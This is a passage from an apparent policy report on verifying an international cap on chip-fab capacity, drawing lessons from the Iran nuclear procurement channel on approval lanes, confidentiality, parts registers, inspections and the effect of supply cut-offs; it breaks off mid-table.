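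The average number of open cases equals the number arriving per day times the average number of days each one takes. If applications took 50 days, the Iran channel's average, an approval body would have about 450 open at any time, compared with an average of fewer than one for the Procurement Working Group.

Reviewing 3,300 applications a year would take about 26,700 hours if an engineer spent one eight-hour day on each. That would require 17 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. Under the Iran procedure, every participating government reviewed each case separately, so seven members following it would need almost 120 reviewers in total.

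Even one experienced government can fall behind with such a workload. The Standard reported that thousands of American applications to export to China were stalled in the summer of 2025, including some for billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment. Hiring more reviewers would also be difficult. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) expects the industry to need more than a million additional skilled workers by 2030, and chipmakers can usually pay more than an international secretariat.

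### What fifty days would cost a fab

A delay matters far more for a broken scanner than for a new one. The illustrative fab from the capacity calculations has five EUV scanners and a cap of 20,000 wafer starts a month. If one scanner waits 50 days for a part, the other four can process 18,432 wafers a month, and the fab loses about 2,600 wafers in total.

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that a foundry sold a 5 nm wafer for about $17,000. At that price, the lost output is worth about $44 million, or nearly $900,000 a day. The cost of leaving the machine idle for 50 days is much smaller, at $4 million to $11 million, if the owner writes off a $150 million to $400 million scanner over five years.

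These losses assume the remaining scanners are in use 80 per cent of the time. If the operator could raise that to 93 per cent, four scanners could reach the cap and the fab would lose no output. A fab without that slack could lose three times as many wafers as in the first calculation.

Running out of photoresist would be much worse, because it would stop every scanner at once. In 50 days without production, the fab would lose about 33,000 wafers, worth some $570 million. An approval body as slow as the Iran channel would therefore do serious damage if it reviewed photoresist deliveries one by one. It could spend the same 50 days reviewing an order for a new scanner at almost no cost, because chipmakers order scanners many months ahead.

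### Three lanes for approval

The Security Council eventually dealt with its backlog of Iraqi contracts by sorting the goods. From March 2000 its sanctions committee exempted food and educational supplies from individual review, and later added medical, water, housing and electrical goods. Some oil-industry spare parts got a faster procedure. In 2002 the Council had UN weapons inspectors screen contracts against a list of sensitive goods. The committee then decided only on the part of a contract that contained a listed item.

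In its own report, published by the UN Security Council (2003), the committee credited the new system with easing humanitarian supply while strengthening control over dual-use goods. The committee was not a neutral judge, and the system ran for less than a year before the war. Still, separating a doubtful item from the rest of a contract is an improvement on the Iran channel, which approved or rejected each proposal as a whole. A fab should not have to wait for routine service because the same contract includes a disputed upgrade.

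A fab agreement could use three lanes: annual site approvals for photoresist, service and routine parts, notification for emergency repairs, and full review for scanners and upgrades. The table estimates the work for a single secretariat, based on ASML's planned EUV capacity for 2027 and its immersion sales in 2024. The number of fabs (ten capped, and twenty uncapped that use EUV), the numbers of emergencies and upgrades, and the hours per case are assumptions.

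| Application | Cases a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual approval for a capped fab | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Annual approval for another EUV fab | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Emergency repair | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| New EUV or immersion scanner | 214 | 40 | 8,560 |
| Field upgrade at a capped fab | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |

Reviews would take about 12,600 hours in total, or eight full-time reviewers worldwide. Even if every estimate were doubled, this would take fewer people than seven governments would need to review each order separately.

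Under annual approvals, operators may exaggerate their needs. An operator that expects to use ten mirrors might ask for fourteen and store the extra four. The secretariat should start from the previous year's measured use, add a small margin and subtract any unused stock. It should also approve the new year's quantities at least two months before the old approval expires, to avoid the late negotiations that SK Hynix has faced.

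In the emergency lane, the supplier would send the part at once, notify the secretariat within a day and submit the evidence within ten working days. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI chips, whose owners would normally give 14 days' notice of a transfer but could report an emergency move afterwards. A supplier could abuse the lane by describing an improved part as an urgent replacement, and the scanner might run faster for weeks before reviewers noticed.

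The supplier should therefore have to recover the broken part, and each emergency delivery should count against the fab's annual allowance. If the review finds that the replacement was an upgrade, the operator should have to remove it or retire the same amount of capacity elsewhere. After a second offence, the fab could lose access to emergency deliveries for a year. That would be a serious penalty because the fab's next breakdown might then have to wait for a full review.

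Objectors could abuse full review more easily than applicants could. A rival government could keep asking for technical details and delay a legitimate replacement. Objecting governments should therefore have to submit all their questions in the first ten working days. The secretariat should then have to give a written decision within 50 calendar days, and if it missed that deadline, the case should pass to the appeals panel. This rule is meant to prevent both automatic approval, which is what silence meant under the Iran deal, and the kind of open-ended delay SK Hynix has faced over its empty cleanroom.

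### Keeping process secrets from competitors

The applications would contain some of the industry's most valuable information. To apply the capacity test, reviewers would need each scanner's speed and overlay, the photoresist dose and the number of exposures per wafer. A request for a new scanner would also reveal an expansion plan, perhaps a year or more before customers and competitors would otherwise learn of it.

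A rival can learn a lot from even an incomplete file. Suppose a fab's cap of 20,000 wafers a month is public and a rival learns that the fab may buy 800 litres of EUV photoresist a month. At two millilitres per coating, that is enough for 400,000 coatings, or 20 per wafer, so the rival can infer that the process uses about 20 EUV layers. If the fab later asks for less photoresist without starting fewer wafers, the rival can guess that the fab's engineers have simplified the process.

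The Procurement Working Group relied on a confidentiality pledge with no penalty for breaking it. Such a pledge would not be adequate for TSMC, whose files would go to the governments of South Korea, the United States, China and Japan. It may have been adequate for an Iranian car-parts maker buying a machine tool, because its factory held few secrets that foreign governments wanted.

Some of those governments also own parts of the industry. The United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025, Chinese state funds have invested in SMIC, and a Japanese state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024. An official who promised to ignore a company's plans would still be working for a government that owns part of a competitor. Proving that a leak had influenced an investment decision would be almost impossible.

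A better arrangement would let only the secretariat read the full file. Members would see a summary with the fab's name, the type of supply, the capacity before and after, and the decision. For a replacement scanner, the summary might show that capacity would rise by 2.5 per cent and that the operator would retire two old machines. China could then check that an American fab has stayed within the tolerance without learning enough to reconstruct its process.

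Chipmakers already accept a weaker form of this. The World Semiconductor Council collects its members' data on emissions and workplace safety as regional totals, and antitrust lawyers attend its meetings. But totals conceal less when they cover few companies. If a published total covered three fabs and one company owned two of them, that company could subtract its own figures and learn the third fab's exactly. The secretariat should therefore publish percentages of each fab's baseline and keep absolute quantities confidential.

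The most sensitive details need not leave the fab. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would examine AI training data under supervision, with a record of everything they opened, and could not take away any storage device. The secretariat's engineers could read exposure recipes in the same way and take away only the resulting capacity figure. Staff should also have to wait several years before working for a chipmaker or toolmaker, although this would make them harder to recruit.

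Governments that saw only summaries could not check the secretariat's work themselves, and if the secretariat misjudged an upgrade, the summary would repeat the mistake. The appeals panel should therefore have access to the full file, and each member government should be able to have it re-examine a fixed number of approvals a year without giving reasons. Governments would also be unable to compare the full file with what their intelligence services know. This would have been a serious loss in Iran, where the buyer might be a front company, but it matters less for a known fab. A government that suspected a particular fab could still give its evidence to the secretariat, which would not have to show it to the fab's host country, as the Iran channel might have required.

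## Checking approved goods and detecting unapproved ones

After an approval body permits a sale, someone has to check that the goods went where the application said they would. Someone also has to look for goods that nobody applied for. The Iran deal had written rules for the first task but left the second largely to customs officers and intelligence services.

### The right to check in Iran

The E3/EU+3 and Iran divided the checking between the IAEA and the sellers' governments. For trigger-list goods, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the intended place of use. For dual-use goods, Iran had to let the exporting state verify the end use, so Germany was responsible for checking the German machine tool at the car-parts factory. The IAEA would know about the sale, but the import rules gave its inspectors no right to visit the factory, so they would have had to use their general powers to visit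 suspect sites.

Resolution 2231 required the exporting state to have a right to verify the use of anything it supplied, and to be able to exercise that right. The Joint Commission left the terms to each exporter and Iran. Its application form had a box for the exporter to tick and an optional space for details. The rules set no notice period or minimum number of visits, and an exporter did not have to report what it found to anyone. An exporter without suitable staff could ask the Joint Commission for experts, and the Commission could also decide to provide them when it approved a sale. In both cases, the experts would join the exporter's check rather than conduct their own.

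Iran promised to let exporters in to check goods on the dual-use list, but this promise did not cover unlisted goods that a government had put through the channel under the catch-all. The exporter of an unlisted pump, for example, still needed the right to verify its use and had to obtain that right from Iran separately.

### What is known of the checks

Nobody has published an account of an end-use check under these rules. By mid-2017 the Security Council had approved ten proposals, and Albright and Stricker knew of no reported check on any of them. Cardi (2017), in *Letter dated 15 December 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator*, counted proposals, notices and visits to the UN's website, but did not mention checks. The nuclear sections of the Secretary-General's half-yearly reports from 2018 to 2020 do not mention them either.

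Some governments may have checked goods without disclosing it. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* complains that even the Joint Commission's final decisions were confidential, so the public might never learn that Iran was importing sensitive goods. For example, an embassy official could have visited a factory near Tehran without anyone outside the two governments knowing.

Albright and Stricker doubted that many exporting countries would send teams, and singled out China as unlikely to be diligent. They wanted the Joint Commission to insist on checks by the seller's government or a trusted member of the six powers. Their doubts are reasonable, because the exporting government has to pay for the visit, and if it finds that the machine is gone, it embarrasses one of its own companies and its own licensing office. But the seller's engineers know the machine, and a customer who wants spare parts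 has a reason to let them in. Leaving checks to exporting countries would have been less risky if those countries had been required to report them.

### Six suspected breaches

In December 2017 the United Nations said it had received no reports of nuclear or dual-use goods reaching Iran without approval. By then the United Arab Emirates had seized at least three suspicious shipments, the first in May 2016, but it did not tell the UN about them until April 2018, when it also reported a fourth. A week later the United States reported two more supplies, of carbon fibre and aluminium alloys. The UN Security Council published both sets of allegations that June, and the Secretariat asked the countries involved to explain.

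Their answers appear in the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General* (2018) and in a UN Security Council report published in June 2019.

| Goods | Reported by | Answer from the countries involved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tungsten segments | UAE | Not listed, because they were no more than 90 per cent tungsten |
| 10 capacitors | UAE | Not listed, because their ratings were too low |
| 1 mass spectrometer | UAE | Listed; investigation still open in June 2019 |
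| 1 titanium rod | UAE | Exporter thought it unlisted; officials needed to examine it |
| Carbon fibre | United States | Not listed |
| At least 50 tonnes of aluminium alloys | United States | No indication that it was listed |

Only the spectrometer was confirmed as a listed item. It is the closest thing to a proven breach in these reports, and it never reached Iran. This kind of spectrometer measures traces of elements and their isotopes, which is useful to a nuclear laboratory but also to a mining company or a hospital. The next report, which the UN Security Council published in December 2019, contained no further news of the spectrometer or the titanium rod.

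The goods had looked alarming because, as Iran Watch's *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* explains, tungsten has uses in nuclear explosive devices and capacitors can help to detonate them. But the approval requirement depended on exact specifications, so a tungsten part just below the threshold could lawfully be exported without approval unless the exporting state judged that it would help forbidden nuclear work.

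The Washington Institute objected that the country of manufacture alone told the Council whether an item met the specifications, and that no outside body checked the answer. A government might well prefer to find that its exporters had done nothing wrong. The spectrometer case suggests that governments did not always do so, since the country that made it confirmed that it was listed. But the United States and the country that made the carbon fibre reached opposite conclusions about the same material, and no laboratory was asked to settle the disagreement.

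### Missile purchases and the German evidence

Most of the other public evidence concerns missiles and conventional weapons, which were outside the procurement channel. Albright and Stricker cite a finding by the intelligence service of the German state of Baden-Württemberg that Iran kept trying to buy goods for long-range missiles throughout 2016. The German federal government told the UN in November 2017 that it had no indications that the nuclear import rules had been breached and no evidence that the missile import rules had been. Both statements may be right, because Iran could have tried to buy missile goods without receiving any.

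The United States alleged in June 2017 that an Iranian entity had received carbon fibre and other missile materials in October 2016. According to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Report on the Iran Deal Resolution*, the Secretary-General could not independently corroborate this. Lincy and Ben Taleblu (2017) complained in *Iran's Compliance with UNSCR 2231* that the UN and its members had done nothing about repeated allegations of missile and arms violations, while the United States responded with sanctions. Some allegations turned out to be minor. In August 2018 the press reported that British customs had stopped missile-related goods at Heathrow. The goods were seals and packing rings that lacked an export licence, which the exporter later applied for and received.

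The United States continued to sanction suppliers in Europe. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC sanctions Procurement Networks for Iranian Military Programs* (2024) describes sanctions against a German-Iranian dual national accused of sending epoxy resin to Iran through front companies, and against a Turkish company that had shipped carbon fibre. These sanctions concerned military programmes, and the US Treasury imposes such sanctions on its own finding, without a trial.

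For nuclear goods, the most useful evidence comes from the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. In its annual report for 2016, it recorded a sharp fall in signs that Iran was trying to buy goods for its nuclear programme, and it found no evidence of a breach of the deal in the leads it could check. For 2021, after Iran had abandoned its commitments, it reported a considerable rise in such signs. The BfV was counting suspicions, and an agency that looks harder will find more of them. Still, the fall and later rise are what one would expect if Iran had mostly kept to the nuclear import rules while the deal worked.

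German prosecutions add little proof of nuclear purchases outside the channel. In September 2021 federal prosecutors had a German-Iranian man arrested on suspicion of exporting laboratory equipment for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. If the accusation was correct, Iran made a nuclear purchase outside the channel while it was still operating. O&W's *Iran embargo criminal proceedings despite loosenings* describes an earlier case, in which prosecutors accused exporters of naming false end users for valves meant for the Arak reactor. Those sales seem to predate the deal. More recently, osna.fm's *Intelligence Warns of Iran's Illegal Procurement Efforts* relays only a forecast, in which the BfV warns that Iran is likely to turn to illegal German exports to rebuild what it lost in its conflicts with Israel and the United States.

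The evidence for illicit military purchases is therefore much stronger than the evidence for illicit nuclear ones. This does not show that the channel worked, because the same smugglers could carry either, and a buyer who wanted carbon fibre for centrifuges could have claimed a civilian use and applied openly. Albright and Stricker point out that Iran and other countries had used carmakers, oil companies and dental firms as fronts, and all three industries were among the users in the early proposals.

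### What a register of approvals adds

With a register of approved imports, inspectors don't have to prove what a suspicious machine is for, because a listed item without a matching approval is itself a breach.

The Iranian cases show that for this to work, an inspector must establish that an item is on the list and that it arrived after the rules began. With the tungsten and carbon fibre, the argument moved from the items' purpose to their specifications but did not become much easier to settle. The UN Secretariat often identified weapons seized around the Gulf as Iranian but could not tell whether they had left Iran before or after the restrictions started in January 2016.

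A fab agreement could avoid the problem of dates by starting with a complete inventory. Inspectors would record the serial number of every scanner, light source, stage, collector mirror and laser chamber in a capped fab, including those in storage. After that, the number of any listed part on the site should be:

*starting stock + approved deliveries − parts returned or destroyed*

Suppose a fab starts the year with five mirrors in its scanners and three in storage. During the year it receives six and returns six, so it should still have eight. A ninth mirror would need an explanation. Even if there were only eight, a mirror whose serial number was not in the register would also need one, since someone might have swapped an old mirror for an improved one.

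This method suits fabs better than it would have suited Iran, because an unregistered EUV mirror or scanner stage must have come from outside the fab, while Iran might have made an unapproved rotor tube itself.

The register should include refusals too. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse a sale, and a second supplier is supposed to consult the first before selling the same item to the same buyer. According to Albright and Stricker, Russia proposed deleting all earlier refusals to Iranian buyers when the deal began. Albright and Stricker wanted the application form to ask about previous refusals instead. A fab operator that one dealer has turned down for a set of stages may try another, and the second dealer should be able to find out about the refusal.

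### Serial numbers, logs and returned parts

The UN's investigations of Iranian missiles show that part numbers can help investigators trace a component's export. After cruise missiles and drones struck Saudi Arabia in 2019, the Secretariat examined the debris and established that parts of the missiles' fuel system had been exported to Iran in March 2018. An ignition coil from one of the drones had been exported there in 2016, according to the UN Security Council. In a later case, the manufacturer of two pressure sensors from missile parts seized in early 2022 said they had been exported in early 2020, but in December 2022 the Secretariat was still trying to trace the full supply chain, the UN Security Council reported.

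A manufacturer usually knows who first bought a part but may know nothing about later owners. Owners of listed chipmaking parts should therefore have to report every resale, loan and scrapping. Without these reports, an inspector can use a mirror's serial number to find out which fab first bought it, but not how it reached another fab.

A fab's control system also logs which wafer entered which machine, when, and with which recipe, because engineers need this to trace faults. Toolmakers and chipmakers share a standard, SEMI E10, for recording whether a machine is producing, idle or under repair. Inspectors could compare these logs with the approved use of each scanner. If a scanner's log shows three days of repair but its exposure counter rose by 9,000 wafers during those days, somebody has altered the log or the counter.

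An operator controls its own logs, so a second copy is important. Scanners can send diagnostic data to the toolmaker, although many chipmakers limit what leaves the building. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, which suggests that a data link exists or can be made. A secure recorder that only the inspectors could open would be less intrusive than a live feed to a foreign company. It could store the machine's location, running hours and exposure count but leave out its recipes.

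Toolmakers already take back many worn parts, mainly because refurbishing them is cheaper than making new ones. ASML's annual reports show that it reused well over four fifths of returned parts in 2024. A fab agreement would need the share of installed parts that customers return, which the reports do not include. The American exemption for replacement parts already requires the replaced parts to be returned or destroyed.

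Service engineers' reports could link all these records. An engineer who replaces a mirror already has to note the machine, the fault, the old part and the new one. American export rules also require companies to keep records of controlled exports for five years. If a report lists a mirror that the register shows in another country, the secretariat has a lead without visiting the fab.

Some mismatches will be mistakes. In November 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending wafers to an affiliate of SMIC without a licence. The company had reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. The secretariat should give an operator a few weeks to explain a wrong serial number before treating the part as smuggled.

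Inspectors also do not have to examine every part on every visit. If a fab holds 200 listed parts and ten are unapproved, a random sample of 50 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one part is unapproved, the chance is 25 per cent. Sampling will probably catch a fab that relies on smuggled parts, but could easily miss one that has bought a single smuggled mirror. It also fails if the operator keeps the unapproved parts in a warehouse the inspectors do not know about.

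### Second-hand machines and independent repairers

The used-equipment trade is a weak point because the manufacturer may no longer be involved. Chipmakers sell old scanners to dealers, banks sell them when a borrower fails, and buyers break some up for parts. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling used chipmaking equipment and were storing it because they feared it would reach Chinese or Russian buyers and bring American penalties. This kept some machines off the market, but the two companies could resume sales at any time.

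Reuters reported in December 2025 that the builders of China's prototype EUV scanner had salvaged components from older ASML machines and obtained others through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to conceal the buyer. It also found older ASML lithography equipment for sale in Chinese online auctions as late as October 2025.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had improved their older immersion scanners with stages, sensors and other parts bought second-hand, and that outside engineering firms had helped to fit them. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, so their accounts carry less weight than a court judgment. If the Financial Times is right, an inspector who checked only the model number on each machine would have missed the upgrade. The register needs separate entries for the listed subsystems inside a scanner, and inspectors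 should measure the scanner's overlay and speed from time to time.

Independent repair firms are harder to regulate than ASML because there are more of them and some work in only one country. An exporting government can forbid its own citizens to repair a capped fab's scanner, but it has no authority over a Chinese firm that sends a Chinese engineer to a Chinese fab. The host government would have to license such firms and make them file the same service reports that the manufacturer files. Inspectors would also need a way to find unlicensed work. Possible signs include fresh seals, altered software versions and parts without service reports.

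A government can legally dismantle old machines, and banning this would waste good parts. A better rule would require the owner of a dismantled scanner to report the serial numbers of its light source, optics and stages as new entries. Each of these parts would need approval before moving to another fab. Smaller parts would go untracked, as they would under almost any rule.

### Third countries and neighbouring plants

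The largest documented case of diverted chip tools involved an American toolmaker, Applied Materials, rather than a smuggler. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the company would pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters, which add impurities to silicon to alter its conductivity, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the required licences. The company had shipped the machines from Massachusetts to its subsidiary in South Korea for assembly, and then on to SMIC. The bureau counted 56 exports in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million. The machines went to a well-known customer at known addresses, so a register that matched deliveries with approvals would probably have exposed the first shipment within weeks.

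Buyers in other cases tried to conceal themselves. In April 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese nationals, accusing them of using an intermediary company to obtain a Californian wafer-cutting machine for a Chinese firm that could not lawfully receive it without a licence. The alleged conspiracy involved one machine and dated back to 2015, which gives some idea of how long such cases take. The indictment does not prove the allegations.

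Spare parts are even easier to smuggle. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2024 that Russian companies had obtained parts for decades-old ASML machines through small Chinese traders, despite sanctions. This trade may have mattered little to advanced chipmaking, but traders who can smuggle parts for old machines can probably smuggle parts for new ones too.

The Emirati seizures suggest that countries should report seizures of goods in transit within a month, so that other customs services can look for related shipments. Countries should also keep the goods until the secretariat has tested them. An independent test would have been the obvious way to settle whether the titanium rod was a listed item.

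A fab can also send its wafers to a machine elsewhere instead of moving the machine. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reported in October 2024 that SMIC had built a bridge to carry wafers between a restricted fab and a neighbouring one that could still buy foreign tools. On paper, each tool was at its licensed location. Inspectors of a capped fab should treat connected buildings as one plant and ask where partly finished wafers come from. Wafers can also travel by lorry in sealed boxes, although each journey adds delay and some risk of contamination.

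### Photoresist from an uncapped fab

Each bottle of photoresist has a batch number, an expiry date and a certificate of its properties. But photoresist has no serial-numbered part that survives use, and once a machine has coated wafers with it, only the empty bottle remains.

The easiest source for a capped fab would be a friendly uncapped one. To process 5,000 wafers a month above its cap of 20,000, the fab from the earlier calculations would need 200 extra litres, or fifty four-litre bottles, at 20 coatings per wafer and two millilitres per coating. Ten uncapped fabs that each buy 230 bottles a month could supply this by passing on five bottles each, about 2 per cent of their purchases, and recording the loss as waste.

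Comparing total purchases with output would not reveal a diversion as small as 20 litres, but tracking individual bottles might, because five missing bottles would be noticeable. The supplier could fit each bottle with a seal and a radio tag, and the coating machine would record the tag when a technician connected the bottle. The fab would return the empties. Some makers of chemical containers already sell tagged bottles, which are meant to stop technicians from connecting the wrong chemical.

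The operator could still draw photoresist from a connected bottle and pour it into another. This is risky because tiny particles can ruin wafers, but a capable fab might manage it. Putting a chemical marker in each customer's photoresist would make such transfers easier to detect. Manufacturers would probably object, since they work hard to remove impurities measured in parts per billion, and it might take months of trials to show that the marker was harmless. Keeping a sealed sample of every batch would be wiser. If inspectors found unexplained photoresist at a capped fab, a laboratory could identify the batch by comparing it with the samples, and the manufacturer's records would show who bought it.

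### A scanner, a mirror and a bottle

The three kinds of goods differ greatly in how easily an inspector can follow them.

| | EUV scanner | Collector mirror | Bottle of EUV photoresist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Serial number, size | Serial number | Batch number, seal or tag |
| Moving it secretly | Very hard | Possible in a crate | Easy, if kept cold |
| Evidence after use | The machine itself | The worn mirror | An empty bottle |
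| Best check | Visit and running log | Exchange of old for new | Tag record and returned bottles |
| Likely to escape notice | Upgraded subsystems | A single extra mirror | A few bottles from each of several fabs |

An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in about 40 containers, and a new owner would need months and expert help to install it. A government could probably detect a missing one from the manufacturer's records alone. Immersion scanners are smaller and far more numerous, and many have had more than one owner, so they fall between the EUV scanner and the mirror in the table.

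Some diversion of mirrors and photoresist will go undetected. But making extra wafers takes both scanner time and photoresist, so an operator would have to evade several kinds of checks for months to exceed the cap by a quarter, though one who exceeded it by 3 per cent probably would not be caught.

### Who should inspect

The secretariat's own inspectors should check the goods, and the exporting government should be free to send an expert. Under the Iran deal, the exporting government checked dual-use goods and the Joint Commission could supply the expert. Reversing these roles would also be simpler for a capped fab, because a single plant may contain Dutch scanners, German optics, American light sources and Japanese photoresist. If four governments had separate rights to inspect, they would either visit constantly or leave the work to one another.

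Toolmakers' engineers visit fabs far more often than any inspector could, so their records should be used as evidence, but the engineers should not act as inspectors themselves. An engineer who reports a customer may lose their employer a contract, and chipmakers have reason to worry about suppliers' access to their secrets. In 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer, who had joined the local unit of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, with obtaining secrets about TSMC's most advanced process. They later charged the unit as well. Requiring accurate service reports, with penalties for false ones, would use what the engineers know without giving them broader access to the fabs.

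Host governments would have to admit the inspectors, and American experience in China suggests that they may need an incentive. US officials need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to check how Chinese companies use American goods, and for long periods the ministry was slow to arrange visits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that a company would go on a warning list if its government blocked a check for 60 days, and could face much stricter controls after another 60. China soon allowed more visits, and that December the department removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the list after satisfactory checks. A fab agreement could set similar deadlines, but in days instead of months for capped fabs, because an operator can remove a mirror or a few bottles overnight.

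The work would need only a small staff. If inspectors worked in pairs, three-day visits to each of ten capped fabs every month would take 720 working days a year. Two such visits a year to each of twenty uncapped EUV fabs would add 240 days, and fifty two-day spot checks at fabs with immersion scanners would add another 200. The total of 1,160 days is work for about six people, or twelve if travel and reports take as long as the visits. These numbers are illustrative and leave out customs laboratories and investigators who would follow suspicious shipments abroad. Even so, the checks would cost little compared with one EUV scanner, and no government is known to have made such checks in Iran's case.

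## What happens when supply is refused or a party leaves

If an inspector finds an unapproved mirror in a capped fab, the obvious way to make the operator give it up is to stop the fab's supplies. That penalty was weak against Iran, which built its own centrifuges and kept expanding its programme after states had stopped sending proposals to the procurement channel. According to IAEA findings in a report that the UN Security Council published in December 2025, Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and held nearly fifty times its permitted stock. It had also gone well beyond the limits on the number and types of its centrifuges.

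Iran may still have needed materials from abroad, such as carbon fibre from old stocks or smuggled shipments. But governments could not stop its enrichment by refusing it machine tools.

### Why a refusal might hurt a fab more

The argument that a refusal would work better against a fab depends on five claims:

1. A fab needs some foreign supplies all the time.
2. The governments that control those supplies would refuse them.
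3. The fab could not store enough to outlast the refusal.
4. Its home country could not produce substitutes in time.
5. The host government would rather return to the agreement than lose the fab's output.

The experience of one Chinese memory company provides some evidence that fabs need continual supplies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) announced restrictions on exports to the company from 30 October 2018, when it had nearly completed a large plant. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would stop by March because imported materials were running out. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers sent by its Taiwanese partner, UMC, had already gone home.

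Jinhua was unusually fragile because it was only starting up and relied on UMC for its manufacturing process. YMTC, which had a working process of its own, kept producing after American toolmakers withdrew staff in 2022. An established fab with similar stocks would probably last longer than Jinhua's five months.

Whether every supplier would refuse depends on the product. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US House Select Committee on the CCP investigation, compared sales to Chinese companies that were on American restricted lists at the time. Three American toolmakers sold them $786 million of goods in 2024, 56 per cent less than in 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold them $4.2 billion, more than three times as much as in 2022. Part of that increase reflects longer lists, but American sales fell despite the longer lists. A fab that can no longer buy American etching tools can often buy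 Japanese ones.

It has no such choice with EUV scanners. ASML depends on Carl Zeiss for optics, and told investors that without them it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. The Netherlands alone could stop most of an EUV fab's service, and Japan alone could stop most of its photoresist, so the supplier countries would not need to act together.

### What Chinese firms bought before controls tightened

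Chinese chipmakers have repeatedly bought ahead of expected controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bought 26 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. When export restrictions ended orders for two newer models, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled within a year. China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking tools in October 2023, 80 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*.

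These figures include ordinary growth as well as hoarding. Chinese companies were building many fabs for older chips, and ASML attributed part of its 2023 increase to a backlog of earlier orders. Still, toolmakers noticed some hoarding. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the tools and spare parts they had bought, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. CSIS infers that many machines had not yet been installed.

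Evidence on parts is more limited. In *Tech war*, Pan quotes an unnamed industry source who said in 2023 that a Beijing equipment company had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components, some of which were not yet under American export controls. Pan also notes the lack of hard data on stockpiling.

Photoresist stocks are better documented, though the evidence comes from South Korea. AnandTech's *Japan’s Ministry Approves Shipments of Industrial Chemicals to South Korea* reports that Korean manufacturers typically held one or two months' worth of the affected materials before Japan's 2019 controls. The first approval for EUV photoresist came after five weeks (Nam, *Japan approves chip material export to Seoul*, 2019), so the episode did not show how long the fabs could manage without new shipments. The brief scare led Samsung to seek several times the usual stock, and by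 20 August it had obtained approval for another six months' supply (SamMobile, *Samsung secures 6 months’ worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions*, 2019).

Hoarding scanners has already weakened one set of controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled foreign machines. A fab agreement would encourage the same hoarding, because negotiations would probably last years and everyone would know that caps were coming. Its members should therefore set each fab's baseline at the date talks begin and count any later purchases as growth.

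### How long a fab could run after a cut-off

If the illustrative fab's five collector mirrors each last ten months and their ages are evenly spread, one wears out every two months.

| Supply cut off | With ordinary stocks | With a large hoard |
|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | All EUV work stops after one or two months | It stops after six months to a year |
| Collector mirrors | With no spares, one scanner stops every two months | With three spares, the first scanner stops after eight months |
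| Service | Accuracy starts to suffer, perhaps within six months | No stock is possible, but trained staff help |
| New scanners | No effect on current output | No effect on current output |

Photoresist would run out first in most cases. With ordinary stocks, the fab would have to stop within about two months. With six months of photoresist and three spare mirrors, it could run at its full permitted rate for half a year. A year's photoresist would let it run normally for about eight months, then more slowly as mirrors failed. The operator could also stretch a six-month stock to a year by halving output, but much of the photoresist would then be close to its expiry date.

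The estimate for service is the least certain. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that some advanced immersion scanners might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and parts. SMIC was still making advanced chips in 2026, but ASML had continued to service machines in China, so nobody has tested the prediction.

With six months of photoresist in stock, the fab could process another 120,000 wafers at its cap of 20,000 a month, enough for about five million working AI chips. If the government wanted the chips sooner, the operator could ignore the cap and run its scanners 93 per cent of the time. It would then process the same wafers in four and a half months, but it could not make more chips in total because the photoresist would run out.

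### What China can make for itself

China is the host with the largest programme to replace foreign tools. In July 2026, the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna began producing immersion scanners, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing, and the newspaper's source said they were far from matching ASML's.

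Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the first units as intended for trials in fabs. Many of their critical parts come from Japan, and supply delays limited the company to building five. Nobody has published the machines' speed or overlay. A related prototype resembles a scanner that ASML introduced in 2008.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older state-backed manufacturer, sounds further along. In November it claimed that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its lithography systems for wafer fabrication were Chinese and that the systems were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high share of Chinese parts is little evidence of how fine a pattern the machines can print, and the remaining parts could include components that only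 foreign companies make well.

China's EUV prototype is much further from production. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese research team has generated about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. The government wants working chips by 2028, although people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

| Supply | Chinese production in 2026 | Prototypes and trials |
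|---|---|---|
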